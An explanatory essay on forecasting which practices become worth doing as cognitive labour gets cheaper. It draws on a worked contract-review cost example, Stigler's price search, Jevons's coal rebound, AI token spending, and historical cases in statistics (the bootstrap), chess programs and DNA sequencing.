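# Forecasting which practices become rational when cognitive labour gets cheap

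## When does a wasteful practice become worth doing?

Cognitive labour is reading, analysing, judging, writing or planning, whether people or machines do it. Until recently nearly all of it needed people, and skilled people are expensive. Firms, governments and households therefore went without much of it, because it would have cost more than it was worth. For example, few people read every contract they sign, auditors check a sample of transactions, and engineers test a handful of the designs they could draw.

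AI systems have made some cognitive labour much cheaper, and some practices that were once wasteful have become worth doing. A practice here means a repeatable way of acting, such as auditing every transaction or testing every design. Forecasting which practices will become worth doing relies on a fairly old branch of economics, the study of what people do when an important input gets cheap. Economists have studied this for coal, arithmetic and the effort of comparing prices.

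A practice becomes worth doing when the total cost of a usable result falls below a threshold equal to the practice's expected benefit per use. The total cost includes the machine's price and the cost of preparing the task, checking the output and correcting errors.

### Reading every contract

A hypothetical firm holds 10,000 contracts, and 2% of them contain an error worth $2,000 to the firm if someone finds it. Reading one contract is therefore worth $40 on average, but a lawyer charges $150 to do it. Reading them all would cost $1.5 million and recover $400,000, so the firm doesn't do it.

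Now suppose a machine reads each contract for $1 and flags 5% of them, including every one with a real error. A lawyer then checks the 500 flagged contracts at $150 each. The machine costs $10,000 and the lawyer $75,000, or $8.50 per contract. The firm now comes out $315,000 ahead by reading every contract.

If the machine's price then drops from a dollar to one cent, the cost per contract falls by 99 cents to $7.51, almost all of which pays for the lawyer. Lowering the share of contracts flagged from 5% to 4% would save $1.50, more than the firm would gain from a free machine. Checking has become the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits how much of a practice is worth doing.

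The machine's price did matter earlier, because with checking at $7.50 per contract, the practice pays only if the machine costs less than $32.50 per contract. A fall from $33 to $32 would therefore lead the firm to adopt the practice, whereas a fall from $1 to one cent, though proportionally much larger, would only reduce its bill. Accuracy can matter more than either price change. If the machine flagged 30% of the contracts, checking would cost $45 per contract, and the firm would lose money even if the machine were free.

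Nobody was reading the contracts before, so an error the machine misses leaves the firm no worse off. If the machine caught only a quarter of the real errors, the benefit would be $10 per contract, still above $8.50. When the machine acts instead of advising, its errors can leave the firm worse off. *The Headless Firm* (2026) models the cost of a task done by an autonomous agent as the cost of computation plus an expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by what the error would cost. The loss grows with the value of the transaction, however cheap the computation gets. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million adds $100 to the expected cost of a task.

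*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same gap. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result can rise because feedback on long tasks is slow and qualified experts are scarce. The paper predicts that many firms will respond by skipping verification and letting hidden risks build up. This result is theoretical, but it points to a real difficulty for forecasters, since a practice can spread once its visible cost falls below the threshold, even if its total cost is still too high.

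Preparation is the other easily forgotten cost. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a tool at Morgan Stanley that gives an adviser a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records about forty seconds after a meeting. The same work used to take thirty minutes. The tool relies on regulated data pipelines, procedures for managing model risk and an oversight group. Much of that expense hardly depends on how many meetings the tool summarises, so the tool can become worthwhile for a large bank well before it does for a small one that faces the same price per use.

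### How far use expands

The firm in the example reads all of its contracts or none. But many practices come in degrees, such as how many suppliers to ask, drafts to write or designs to test. In *The Economics of Information*, the economist George Stigler (1961) analysed the simple case of a buyer who does not know which seller is cheapest. In February 1959, Chevrolet dealers in Chicago asked from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical model. Each extra quote takes the buyer time and may turn up a lower price.

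The gain from each extra quote shrinks quickly. The standard deviation of those Chevrolet prices was $42. If they followed a bell curve, a second quote would save the buyer about $24 on average, and a tenth would save a little over $2. Stigler's rule is to keep searching until the cost of another quote equals the expected saving from it. A buyer for whom each visit costs $5 in time would stop after five dealers.

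The algebra is easiest when prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lowest of *n* quotes then averages 1/(*n* + 1). If getting each quote costs *c*, the buyer's total outlay averages 1/(*n* + 1) + *cn*. Treating *n* as continuous, this is smallest when 1/(*n* + 1)² = *c*, so the best number of quotes is 1/√*c* − 1.

| Cost per quote | Best number of quotes | Average price found | Total spent on quotes |
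|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The cost of a quote falls a hundredfold between the last two rows, and the number of quotes rises elevenfold. Asking 99 sellers is the right choice at the new cost, though it would look absurd to anyone used to the old one. Total spending on quotes still drops by almost nine-tenths, because the later quotes save so little.

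The larger the stakes, the more a practice can cost per use and still be worth doing. Stigler points out that the saving from getting another quote is roughly the quantity bought times the expected fall in price, so a buyer of a thousand units has reason to search much harder than a buyer of one.

### When spending rises instead

In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal consumption, although many people at the time hoped they would stretch the country's reserves. The coal an industry burns is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one uses. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, demand grows, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the old ones saved.

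Jevons's main example was Scottish iron. Coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level, and total coal use then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. Cheaper smelting cannot have been the only cause, and Jevons quotes a passage in which it explains the growth of the iron trade only "in some part". He treated household fires separately, and expected that coal saved there would mostly stay in the ground for later generations.

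The same chapter describes a threshold. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." John Smeaton later nearly doubled the efficiency of the engines then in use, and James Watt more than doubled it again. Steam engines, which had been barely commercial, became worth installing, so coal consumption rose.

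Economists call the rise in use that follows a fall in cost a rebound. Stigler's buyer and Jevons's ironmasters both show one, but only the ironmasters' was large enough to increase the total. Whether the total rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. Spending is price times quantity, so a price cut raises spending only if the elasticity is greater than one (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). For coal, the relevant price is that of the useful work, so if efficiency doubles, coal use rises only when people want more than twice as much work. In the search example the elasticity is about one half, so spending falls.

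The elasticity of demand for a practice also changes with price. In the contract example, the firm spends nothing on machine reading while the price is above $32.50. Just below that price it spends nearly $325,000. At $1 it spends $10,000, and at one cent $100, because it has no more contracts to read. Demand is extremely sensitive to price at the threshold and quite insensitive below it. An economy contains many practices with different thresholds, so total spending can keep growing as long as new practices become worthwhile fast enough for spending on them to outweigh the savings on old ones.

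The evidence so far on which pattern AI follows is mixed. Demirer and colleagues compared providers that charged different prices for the same openly available model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, and estimated elasticities of 1.08 to 1.11. Those figures include customers who moved from one provider to another, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, the marketplace's own account of a discount in summer 2026, likewise reports that most of the discounted models' gain in share came from rival labs. Demirer and colleagues concluded that price cuts probably do not raise total spending in the short run, but they left the long run open because firms need time to decide what to use AI for.

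Figures for whole years look much more like those for coal. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy Bain. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the cost of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies meter use, fell by half, while token consumption grew by 450%. This implies that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

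*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that tokens per request among coding agents rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October as the quality-adjusted price fell. The models also improved over the year, and more capable models clearly attracted heavier work, so the increase was not purely a response to price. The paper's estimate of the effect of price alone on tokens per request was slightly negative or slightly positive, depending on the method. A forecaster who attributed the whole increase to lower prices would probably expect too much from the next price cut.

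### What gains value when thinking gets cheap

In the contract example, before machine reading was available, a lawyer's reading of a contract was worth $40 and cost $150, so the firm bought none. Now the lawyer reads only flagged contracts, 40% of which contain a real error, so each reading is worth $800 and the firm buys 500 of them. The lawyer's checking is a complement to machine reading, meaning that it becomes more valuable when machine reading becomes cheap.

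*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) describes machine learning as a drop in the cost of prediction, and compares it with the way semiconductors cut the cost of arithmetic. Cheap arithmetic first made accounting cheaper. Then people found ways to use it on problems that had not looked like arithmetic, such as photography, which had depended on chemistry. The parts of a digital camera gained value because they worked together with cheap arithmetic, while film chemicals lost value because arithmetic replaced them.

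They argued that the key complement to prediction is judgement, meaning weighing how good or bad each possible outcome would be. A diagnosis is a prediction, but it takes judgement to decide whether a treatment's side effects are worth bearing for a patient of a given age and family situation. If diagnosis gets cheap, doctors will diagnose more often and catch more conditions early, so patients will face more decisions about treatment and demand for judgement will rise.

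A reader who replied to the post found the weak point by asking why anyone would still need to ask people what they would decide if a machine could predict it. Another reader made the objection more precise, arguing that prediction complements judgement when it concerns the state of the world but replaces it when it concerns human choices. The economists' own example of self-driving cars is of the second kind, since the car's software predicts what a human driver would do.

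Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later narrowed their claim that human judgement will become more valuable. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* models a choice between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on circumstances. Working out the payoff in each circumstance takes effort, and prediction and judgement are complements only if this is not too difficult. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) found that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers the return to others. The original claim is therefore too coarse to forecast with, and a forecaster has to ask which kind of judgement is involved and whether a machine could learn to imitate it.

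MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) starts from the same question and gives an example from outside AI. Starbucks automated more and more of its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited details such as handwritten notes on cups. Coffee had become easy to produce, and customers would come back for the hospitality.

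### If checking gets cheap as well

Checking has been the expensive part so far, but that may change. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a model named after Jevons and designed to make quick, structured decisions for other software, such as scoring a document or routing a case. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Richard Hill (2026) uses the model to ask whether cheap evaluation would lead organisations to evaluate far more than they do now.

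Hill hypothesises that organisations will do more evaluation if its cost and delay fall far enough, if they have substantial unmet demand for it, and if the surrounding costs do not dominate. A firm that samples a tenth of its transactions might then check them all, judge a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, or check work at every stage instead of only at the end.

The hypothesis fails where an organisation has little use for more checks, where each extra check adds little, or where integration and review cost far more than the machine. Legal limits or distrust of the evaluator could also prevent a rebound. Hill offers no data on whether one has occurred, and treats TypeSafe's performance figures as a vendor's claims. The argument is still useful for deciding what to measure, which is the total cost of a usable evaluation within a workflow, including gathering evidence, setting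 criteria and handling exceptions.

In the contract example, suppose a second machine re-examines the 500 flagged contracts for $1 each and correctly clears 200 of the 300 false alarms. The lawyer now reads 300 contracts, and the cost per contract drops from $8.50 to $5.55. That saving depends on the second machine making different mistakes from the first. Hill cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine leading AI models acted as judges on three sets of language tasks. Because their errors overlapped, the nine together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

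Other limits remain even when evaluators are independent. A machine may apply a rule easily, but that doesn't settle whether the rule is right, and no evaluator can recover a fact left out of the summary it receives. Someone also has to decide which flags deserve attention and who may act on them. Hill expects the bottleneck to move to a different place in each organisation, which seems more plausible than every organisation facing the same new one.

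Total human work could rise or fall, depending on how much checking people were doing before. The firm in the example went from no readings by lawyers to 500. Suppose a similar firm, using the same machine at the same price, had been paying lawyers to read a 10% sample, perhaps because a regulator required it. That firm would go from 1,000 readings to 500 if the machine's screening satisfied the regulator.

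### Three kinds of change

Cheap cognitive labour can change behaviour in several ways, and forecasters go wrong when they confuse them. In the simplest case, people do the same task at lower cost, as when a lawyer who already reads a contract uses a machine to read it faster. Existing budgets show where this can happen, and people cannot save more than they now spend.

Tasks that become worth doing are harder to spot than tasks people already do, because they don't appear in any budget. For example, a firm that leaves contracts unread pays no fees for reading them and employs nobody to do it. To find such tasks, a forecaster has to estimate the benefit of something people don't do, and then how far its total cost is from the level at which it would be worth doing.

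The third kind of change is a second-order effect, a change in behaviour caused by other people's use of a technology or their reactions to it. Stigler's model contains one. The calculation of 99 quotes takes the spread of prices as given, but when many buyers search harder, fewer of them pay the high prices, and the spread narrows. Each buyer then gains less from searching. Making writing easier can have a similar effect on signals that carry information because they take effort, such as a tailored job application.

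Once the firm's trading partners learn that it reads every contract, they may draft more carefully. If real errors fell from 200 to below about 30 in 10,000 while false alarms continued at the same rate, reading every contract would cost more than it saved. The firm might then stop, and its partners would have less reason to be careful.

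## What became worth doing when computation got cheap?

Before electronic computers, people did arithmetic by hand or with desk calculators, so many methods that scientists could easily describe took too much work to use. Efron and Hastie (2016) recount that computing speed rose a millionfold from the 1950s to the 1990s. One extremely laborious statistical method became routine. In chess, a machine that examined 200 million positions a second beat the world champion, and two decades later a program that examined far fewer played even better.

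### How far off is an estimate?

The United States had 82 law schools in 1973. Diaconis and Efron (1983), in *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics*, took a random sample of 15 and compared each entering class's average undergraduate grades with its average score on the law school admission test. The correlation between the two averages was 0.776. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line.

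A different sample of 15 schools would have given a different correlation. To judge how far to trust 0.776, a statistician needs to know how much the correlation varies from sample to sample, but usually has only one sample.

The statistician Ronald Fisher found a mathematical answer in 1915. He assumed that the data came from a bell-shaped distribution, in which most schools are near the average on both measures and fewer are further out. Under that assumption, a formula gives the spread from a single sample. For the law schools, it implies that 68% of samples would have correlations within a band 0.226 wide. But the law schools did not fit the assumption, and a statistician with only 15 data points would have had no good way to find that out.

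Efron's bootstrap, which dates from 1977, replaces the formula with repetition:

1. Pick one of the 15 schools at random, write down its two averages and put it back.
2. Do this 15 times, to make an artificial sample of 15.
3. Calculate the correlation in the artificial sample.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times and see how widely the correlations spread.

Because each school goes back before the next draw, a typical artificial sample leaves out about five schools and includes some of the others more than once. The method relies on the original sample resembling the population. If it does, resampling it produces about as much variation as drawing new samples from the population would.

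Of the 1,000 artificial samples, 680 had correlations between 0.654 and 0.908. Diaconis and Efron chose this example because data existed for all 82 schools, so they could check the answer against the true correlation, which was 0.761. They also had a computer draw a million samples of 15 from the 82 schools to see how much the correlation varied.

| Method | Width of the band containing 68% of correlations |
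|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 0.226 |
| Bootstrap with 1,000 artificial samples | 0.254 |
| A million real samples | 0.270 |

The bootstrap came closer than the formula, though one example cannot show that it usually does. It would have failed badly if the 15 schools had happened to lie on a straight line, because every artificial sample would have done so too, and the band would have had almost no width. Diaconis and Efron point out that a few samples will always mislead in this way, and nobody can know beforehand which ones.

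### What the repetition cost

Calculating one correlation took about five minutes with a desk calculator, so a thousand would have taken 83 hours, or two working weeks. Hardly anyone would have spent that long to widen a band from 0.226 to 0.254. By 1983, a medium-sized computer could calculate a correlation in a ten-thousandth of a second, three million times faster. The whole analysis took less than a second and cost less than a dollar. Diaconis and Efron described the general change in computing speed and cost as "measured in multiples of a million".

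The bootstrap was much more useful where no formula existed. In one example, 88 students each took five tests. A computer can find the weighted average of the scores that separates the students most, and then a second, independent set of weights, which here contrasted open-book tests with closed-book ones. Statisticians had worked for fifty years on how much such weights would change with different students. They had partial answers for the first set, provided the data followed a bell curve, and knew little about the second. A large computer could run 100 bootstrap repetitions in about two seconds. Across these repetitions, the first set of weights was stable, while the weights on the open-book tests in the second set varied considerably.

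The labour of arithmetic had therefore also limited the questions that statisticians asked. Diaconis and Efron observe that theory had concentrated on a few quantities, such as averages and correlations, because formulas could handle them. Once computers could repeat calculations quickly, researchers could assess the accuracy of almost anything they could compute. Efron (2003), in *Second Thoughts on the Bootstrap*, gives the example of an evolutionary tree for 11 species of malaria parasite. Researchers resampled the genetic data 200 times and rebuilt the tree each time. A branch suggesting a recent link between human and primate malaria appeared in 193 of the 200 trees, which gave them 96.5% confidence in it.

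Computing has become much cheaper since 1983. *To Think Like a Statistician* (Efron, 2026) fits a curve to the kidney function of 159 volunteers and uses the bootstrap to show how uncertain the curve is. Efron writes that Carl Friedrich Gauss could have calculated the curve in the early 1800s, but might have been put off by the computation the bootstrap requires. The bootstrap took a millionth of a second on Efron's laptop. For a problem as small as the law schools, though, the later fall in price made little difference, because the analysis already cost less than a dollar.

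### Ideas that waited for the price

Statisticians had thought of similar methods decades before computing was cheap enough to use them widely. *A Short Prehistory of the Bootstrap* (Hall, 2003) describes an example from a 1969 textbook by the social scientist Julian Simon. Simon had the 1961 price of a brand of whiskey in 43 American states. In 16 of them the state had a monopoly on liquor shops, and in the other 27 the shops were privately owned. To test whether prices differed between the two groups, Simon told readers to write the prices on playing cards, then repeatedly shuffle them and deal out 16. If the 16 dealt cards rarely differ from the other 27 by as much as the real groups did, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

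Simon's procedure is a permutation test carried out by Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a result from repeated random trials. Statisticians had discussed permutation tests since the 1930s. According to Hall, until the late 1960s they valued these tests mainly as a justification for formulas that were easier to compute, and the tests became widely used only once computers were cheap. Simon expected wider use, and wrote that the approach "holds great promise for the future".

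Other statisticians looked for ways to use fewer repetitions. By the late 1950s the US Census Bureau was estimating the accuracy of survey averages by repeatedly picking a half-sample, made up of one of two observations from each subgroup of a population. Part of the error in this estimate is proportional to 1/*B*, where *B* is the number of repetitions. Repetitions were expensive, so P. J. McCarthy showed in 1969 how to choose the half-samples so that much of this error cancelled out. With a cheap computer, a statistician can reduce the error by increasing *B* instead.

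Efron predicted in a 1979 article subtitled "Thinking the Unthinkable" that growth in computing would turn methods once thought absurd into common tools, as Lerner recounts in *Efron's Development of the Bootstrap*. *Statistical Theory and the Computer* (Efron and Gong, 1981) lists the techniques the article discussed, including the bootstrap and cross-validation, which tests a prediction rule on data held back when fitting it. It also notes that typical analyses still relied mainly on ideas from fifty years earlier. The prediction turned out well, since the bootstrap became a standard tool and cross-validation became standard in machine learning. But computers were already fast enough for many of these methods in 1979, so Efron was predicting what statisticians would do with cheap computation more than how cheap it would get.

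Simon later claimed to have invented the bootstrap, and in 1994 began saying so in advertisements for statistical software. In *Efron, Simon, and the Bootstrap*, Bruce (2021), who worked with Simon, reports that Efron replied by accepting that one example in Simon's book was "quite bootstrap-like", but added that "an example does not make a theory." Hall found that Simon's methods in 1969 were largely permutation tests. Cheap computing made the bootstrap's repetitions practical, but Bruce thinks Efron's theory was also essential to its acceptance, because many statisticians doubted that such a simple procedure could be sound.

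A method can be sound and practical to compute, yet go unused. Looking back after 25 years, Efron wrote that the more accurate bootstrap methods for confidence intervals, the ranges likely to contain a true value, did not seem to be widely applied. In one example, 15 pairs of values had a correlation of 0.562, and the exact 90% interval was 0.155 to 0.790. The standard formula gave 0.271 to 0.830, while an approximation to one of the bootstrap methods came closer, at 0.188 to 0.775. Even experienced statisticians seemed content with the standard formula, although some used the bootstrap to calculate one of its inputs.

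### Two ways to search for a chess move

Chess programmers could make a computer calculate sparingly, as a skilled person does, or calculate far more than any person could. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described both strategies, each of which needs a way to score a position. Shannon suggested adding up the pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then adjusting for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move.

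A type A program examines every possible sequence of moves to a fixed depth. A type B program follows only the promising sequences and scores a position only when it is fairly stable, such as when no exchange of pieces is under way.

Shannon expected type A to be "both slow and a weak player". A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so there are about 1,000 possible sequences of one move by each side and about a billion of three moves by each side. At a million evaluations a second, which Shannon thought very optimistic, choosing a single move would take more than 16 minutes. The program would also stop at exactly three moves, even in the middle of an exchange. By contrast, when the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked a chess master to think aloud about a position, the master considered 44 positions.

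Shannon therefore preferred type B, but did not want a program that copied people exactly. Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought they should calculate more than a person does, with some selection to reduce waste.

Early programs were of both types. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a type A program on the MANIAC I computer at Los Alamos. On a simplified six-by-six board, it took 12 minutes to look four half-moves ahead (a half-move is a move by one side) and could beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched equally deep on a full board in 8 minutes and played like a passable amateur. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient search algorithms made type A programs stronger.

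The algorithms mattered a great deal, because looking one half-move further multiplies the work of a full search by about 30. Alpha-beta pruning, which is not in Shannon's paper, stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows it to be no better than a move already considered, and it still chooses as good a move as a full search would. At a depth of six half-moves, a full search scores about 730 million positions, while alpha-beta scores about 54,000 in the best case. A program gets near the best case only if it examines the strongest moves first, so it helps to have a rough idea of which moves those are.

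### How much of Deep Blue was brute force?

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's slides for the Hot Chips conference describe a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each containing 16 specialised chess chips, that examined an average of 200 million positions a second. At that rate, Shannon's billion evaluations would take five seconds.

Speed alone would have let Deep Blue search only one half-move deeper than the six in Shannon's example. In three minutes it could examine 36 billion positions, enough for a full search of seven half-moves. With perfect alpha-beta pruning, it would have searched about thirteen half-moves deep by examining the same number of positions.

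Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. According to the slides, "chip speed is secondary", and the designers wanted the chip to include every evaluation term from chess books. They also created terms to deal with every known weakness of chess computers. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) also calls speed secondary, though still important. The designers could have made a faster chip, but thought it too risky in the time they had before the match.

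The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a different lesson from the match. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have ultimately been the most effective "by a large margin". Researchers tend to build in their own knowledge because it helps in the short term, but this takes time away from methods that improve as computers do, and complicates programs in ways that make extra computing power harder to use. Deep Blue, one of his main examples, won by "massive, deep search", to the dismay of researchers who had tried to exploit human understanding of chess.

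Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, agrees about the search but objects that Deep Blue was also "a triumph of expert knowledge of chess". The IBM slides support this objection. Deep Blue combined search with expert knowledge, so its win doesn't show which of them would have won alone.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is better evidence for Sutton's argument. Nielsen notes that it started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, with no hand-designed chess features. It soon played better than any human. It examined tens of thousands of positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. It scored them with a neural network that had learned from its own games.

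Like a type B program, AlphaZero searched selectively and judged positions well, but its judgement came from computation. The training games took an enormous amount of calculation before AlphaZero played its first match, and each network evaluation required far more arithmetic than adding up the value of the pieces. Shannon had imagined something similar, a higher-level program that would adjust the scoring formula according to the results of games, but thought the methods then available were "not very practical".

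Critics of the brute-force account are right that extra speed won only in combination with better methods. This hurts Sutton's claim less than it seems to, because alpha-beta pruning and learning from self-play are themselves general methods that turn computation into better play. The hand-written knowledge in Deep Blue is a stronger objection. It was part of the winning machine 47 years after Shannon's paper, and AlphaZero did without it two decades after that. Nielsen questions the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim, and that word is the main problem for forecasting. The claim fits the long history of chess quite well, but somebody choosing how to build a chess program in 1970 or 1990 would have been wrong to leave human knowledge out.

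### What a forecaster could have known in 1970

In Efron and Hastie's account, computing speed rose about a thousandfold every twenty years on average, which means it doubled about every two years. If costs fell at the same rate, the law-school analysis that cost less than a dollar in 1983 would have cost up to about $90 in 1970. A well-funded project could already have afforded repetition on this scale, and a forecaster in 1970 who expected the trend to continue could have predicted that the cost would soon be trivial.

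The forecaster could also have named some of the practices that would benefit. Permutation tests had been in the journals for decades, Simon's book was on sale, and McCarthy's work on saving repetitions showed that statisticians wanted more repetitions than they could run. It would have been much harder to foresee that one simple procedure would work for such a wide range of statistics, or that Efron and others would prove it. The forecaster also could not have inferred from the price trend that statisticians would adopt the bootstrap but largely ignore its more accurate intervals.

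The same trend can be used to estimate when chess programs could search deeper. Each extra half-move multiplies the work of a full search by 30, which takes about ten years of progress at this rate. With ideal pruning, the factor is only about 5.5, which takes about five years. Specialised chips could shorten these times, but forecasters could not tell from the general trend by how much. A bigger problem was that nobody knew how deep a program had to search to beat a world champion, so even a perfect forecast of computing speed would not have told them when it would happen.

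Hsu was in a better position in 1999 because Deep Blue's victory had shown what search speed was enough, at least with that program's knowledge of chess. Each of Deep Blue's chips searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and Hsu calculated that a new design using a newer manufacturing process could reach about 30 million. Hsu wrote that such a chip might let a desktop computer or even a laptop defeat the world champion. Hsu still assumed that a champion-level program would need to search millions of positions a second. AlphaZero later showed that this was unnecessary.

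## What became worth doing when DNA sequencing got cheap?

DNA sequencing determines the order of bases, the chemical units along a strand of DNA. The human genome, one representative set of human DNA, has about three billion of them. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, spent about $300 million on a first draft and another $150 million on finishing it, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). By 2022, a draft of a person's genome cost around $500.

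Computing got cheaper fairly steadily, so a forecaster could extend the trend, but most of the fall in sequencing costs came within about four years. Some of the practices that followed had little to do with reading anyone's genome.

### How the cost fell

Since 2001, NHGRI has collected cost data from the sequencing centres it funds. The table uses figures from *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio). The table's last column shows how far costs would have fallen if they had halved every two years, as computing costs roughly did.

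| Period | Cost per genome | Actual fall | Fall at computing's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 to Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 8-fold |
| Oct 2007 to Jan 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,666 | 930-fold | 4-fold |
| Jan 2012 to Jan 2015 | $7,666 to $3,970 | 1.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Jan 2015 to Oct 2015 | $3,970 to $1,245 | 3.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Oct 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 to $562 | 2.2-fold | 10-fold |

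DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* gives the 2022 figure as $525.

Sequencing costs began falling much faster than computing costs in January 2008, when NHGRI's centres replaced machines that read 500 to 600 bases at a time with machines that read huge numbers of much shorter fragments in parallel. A second, smaller drop came in 2015 with a system that ran many instruments side by side. Since then, sequencing costs have fallen more slowly than computing costs.

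NHGRI calculated the cost per genome, since for years the centres mostly sequenced other things. It multiplied the cost of reading a million bases (a megabase) by the size of the genome in megabases and the number of times each base has to be read. It assumed six readings for the older machines and 30 for most of the newer ones, which read shorter fragments that are harder to fit together. The cost of a megabase therefore fell even faster than the cost of a genome, from $397 in October 2007 to 9 cents in January 2012.

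The centres' output rose more than 100,000-fold, from about 35,000 megabases in the year to September 2002 to 4.3 billion megabases in the year to November 2020. Even this very large rebound did not raise NHGRI's spending on the centres, which fell from a peak of $199 million to $60 million. Hospitals, companies and other funders were also buying sequencing by then, so total spending may well have risen.

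### The dispute over shotgun sequencing

No machine could read a human chromosome from end to end, so laboratories read short fragments and fitted them together where their sequences overlapped. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle. The puzzle is hard because many sequences are repeated in the human genome, and two fragments that contain the same repeat can seem to overlap even when they come from different chromosomes.

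The Human Genome Project dealt with this by mapping first. Its laboratories cut the genome into pieces, typically of 40,000 to 400,000 bases, copied each piece in bacteria and worked out where it belonged. They then broke up one piece at a time, read the fragments and reassembled them. Repeats elsewhere in the genome could not cause confusion, because the fragments being reassembled all came from the same piece.

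*Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (Weber and Myers, 1997) proposed skipping the map. Laboratories would read random fragments of the whole genome until they had covered each base ten times on average, and a computer would assemble all the fragments at once. If fragments fall at random, the share of the genome left uncovered is about *e*^(−*c*), where *c* is the average number of times each base is read. That share is 14% for two readings, 0.7% for five and 0.005% for ten. In the proposal's simulation, the average unbroken stretch of sequence grew from 4,800 bases at fourfold coverage to 226,000 at tenfold.

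To get past repeats, laboratories would read both ends of pieces about 10,000 bases long. If the ends lay on either side of a repeat, the computer could link the stretches they belonged to and estimate the distance between them. Weber and Myers estimated that 100 workstations could do the assembly in 300 days, and expected computers to keep improving. They estimated that the raw reading would cost $300 million and the software and computing $90 million, compared with about $900 million for the existing method. Filling the remaining gaps would cost extra.

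Green (1997) replied in *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* that the simulation had not assembled anything. It placed fragments at random and assumed that a computer would join them correctly outside the repeats. Real repeats came in clusters and in long, nearly identical copies. Worse, nobody would discover a failure until most of the money had been spent, whereas problems with the existing method showed up one piece at a time.

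Green also thought the shotgun method would not save money. Mapping and preparing the pieces took less than 10% of the existing budget, while raw reading took 60% to 70% at about sevenfold coverage. Tenfold coverage would raise the cost of reading to about 70% × 10/7, or 100% of the old total, not counting the cost of filling gaps. Green expected the shotgun method to cost perhaps twice as much overall. It would also require buying all the reads early, before better machines made them cheaper.

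The public project kept its method. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and partners announced a company, later named Celera, that would use the shotgun approach. The plan relied on new machines that could run around the clock, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the public project. Celera and the public project both published drafts in 2001, but these did not settle the argument. In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, Waterston, Lander and Sulston pointed out that Celera had cut the public project's assembled sequence into evenly overlapping fragments and mixed them with its own. All three were leaders of the public project, but they backed their objection with a test on chromosome 22. A computer typically rebuilt stretches of 421,000 bases from evenly spaced fragments at twofold coverage, but only 11,000 from random fragments at fivefold coverage.

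Celera provided a better test in December 2001, when it assembled the genome without using the public project's assembled sequence. In *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, Istrail, Sutton and colleagues compared this assembly with the nearly finished public reference. At 5.3-fold coverage, it reconstructed 92.7% of the reference, with 97% of the matching sequence in the right order and orientation. Venter had predicted fewer than 5,000 unbroken stretches at tenfold coverage. Celera got 211,493 at about half that coverage. The geneticist Maynard Olson had predicted more than 100,000 disconnected components, too many to place on the chromosomes. But paired reads linked Celera's stretches into 4,940 groups, and 330 of these held 99% of the sequence.

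Green was right about repeats, since nearly half of the missing sequence involved long duplications, but the shotgun method spread anyway. Powledge reported in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that it had become a conventional way to sequence genomes by the end of 2002. By then the public mouse project had used it to produce a better draft than the first human one. In 2007 *The Diploid Genome Sequence of an Individual Human* described one person's genome assembled entirely from about 32 million random reads.

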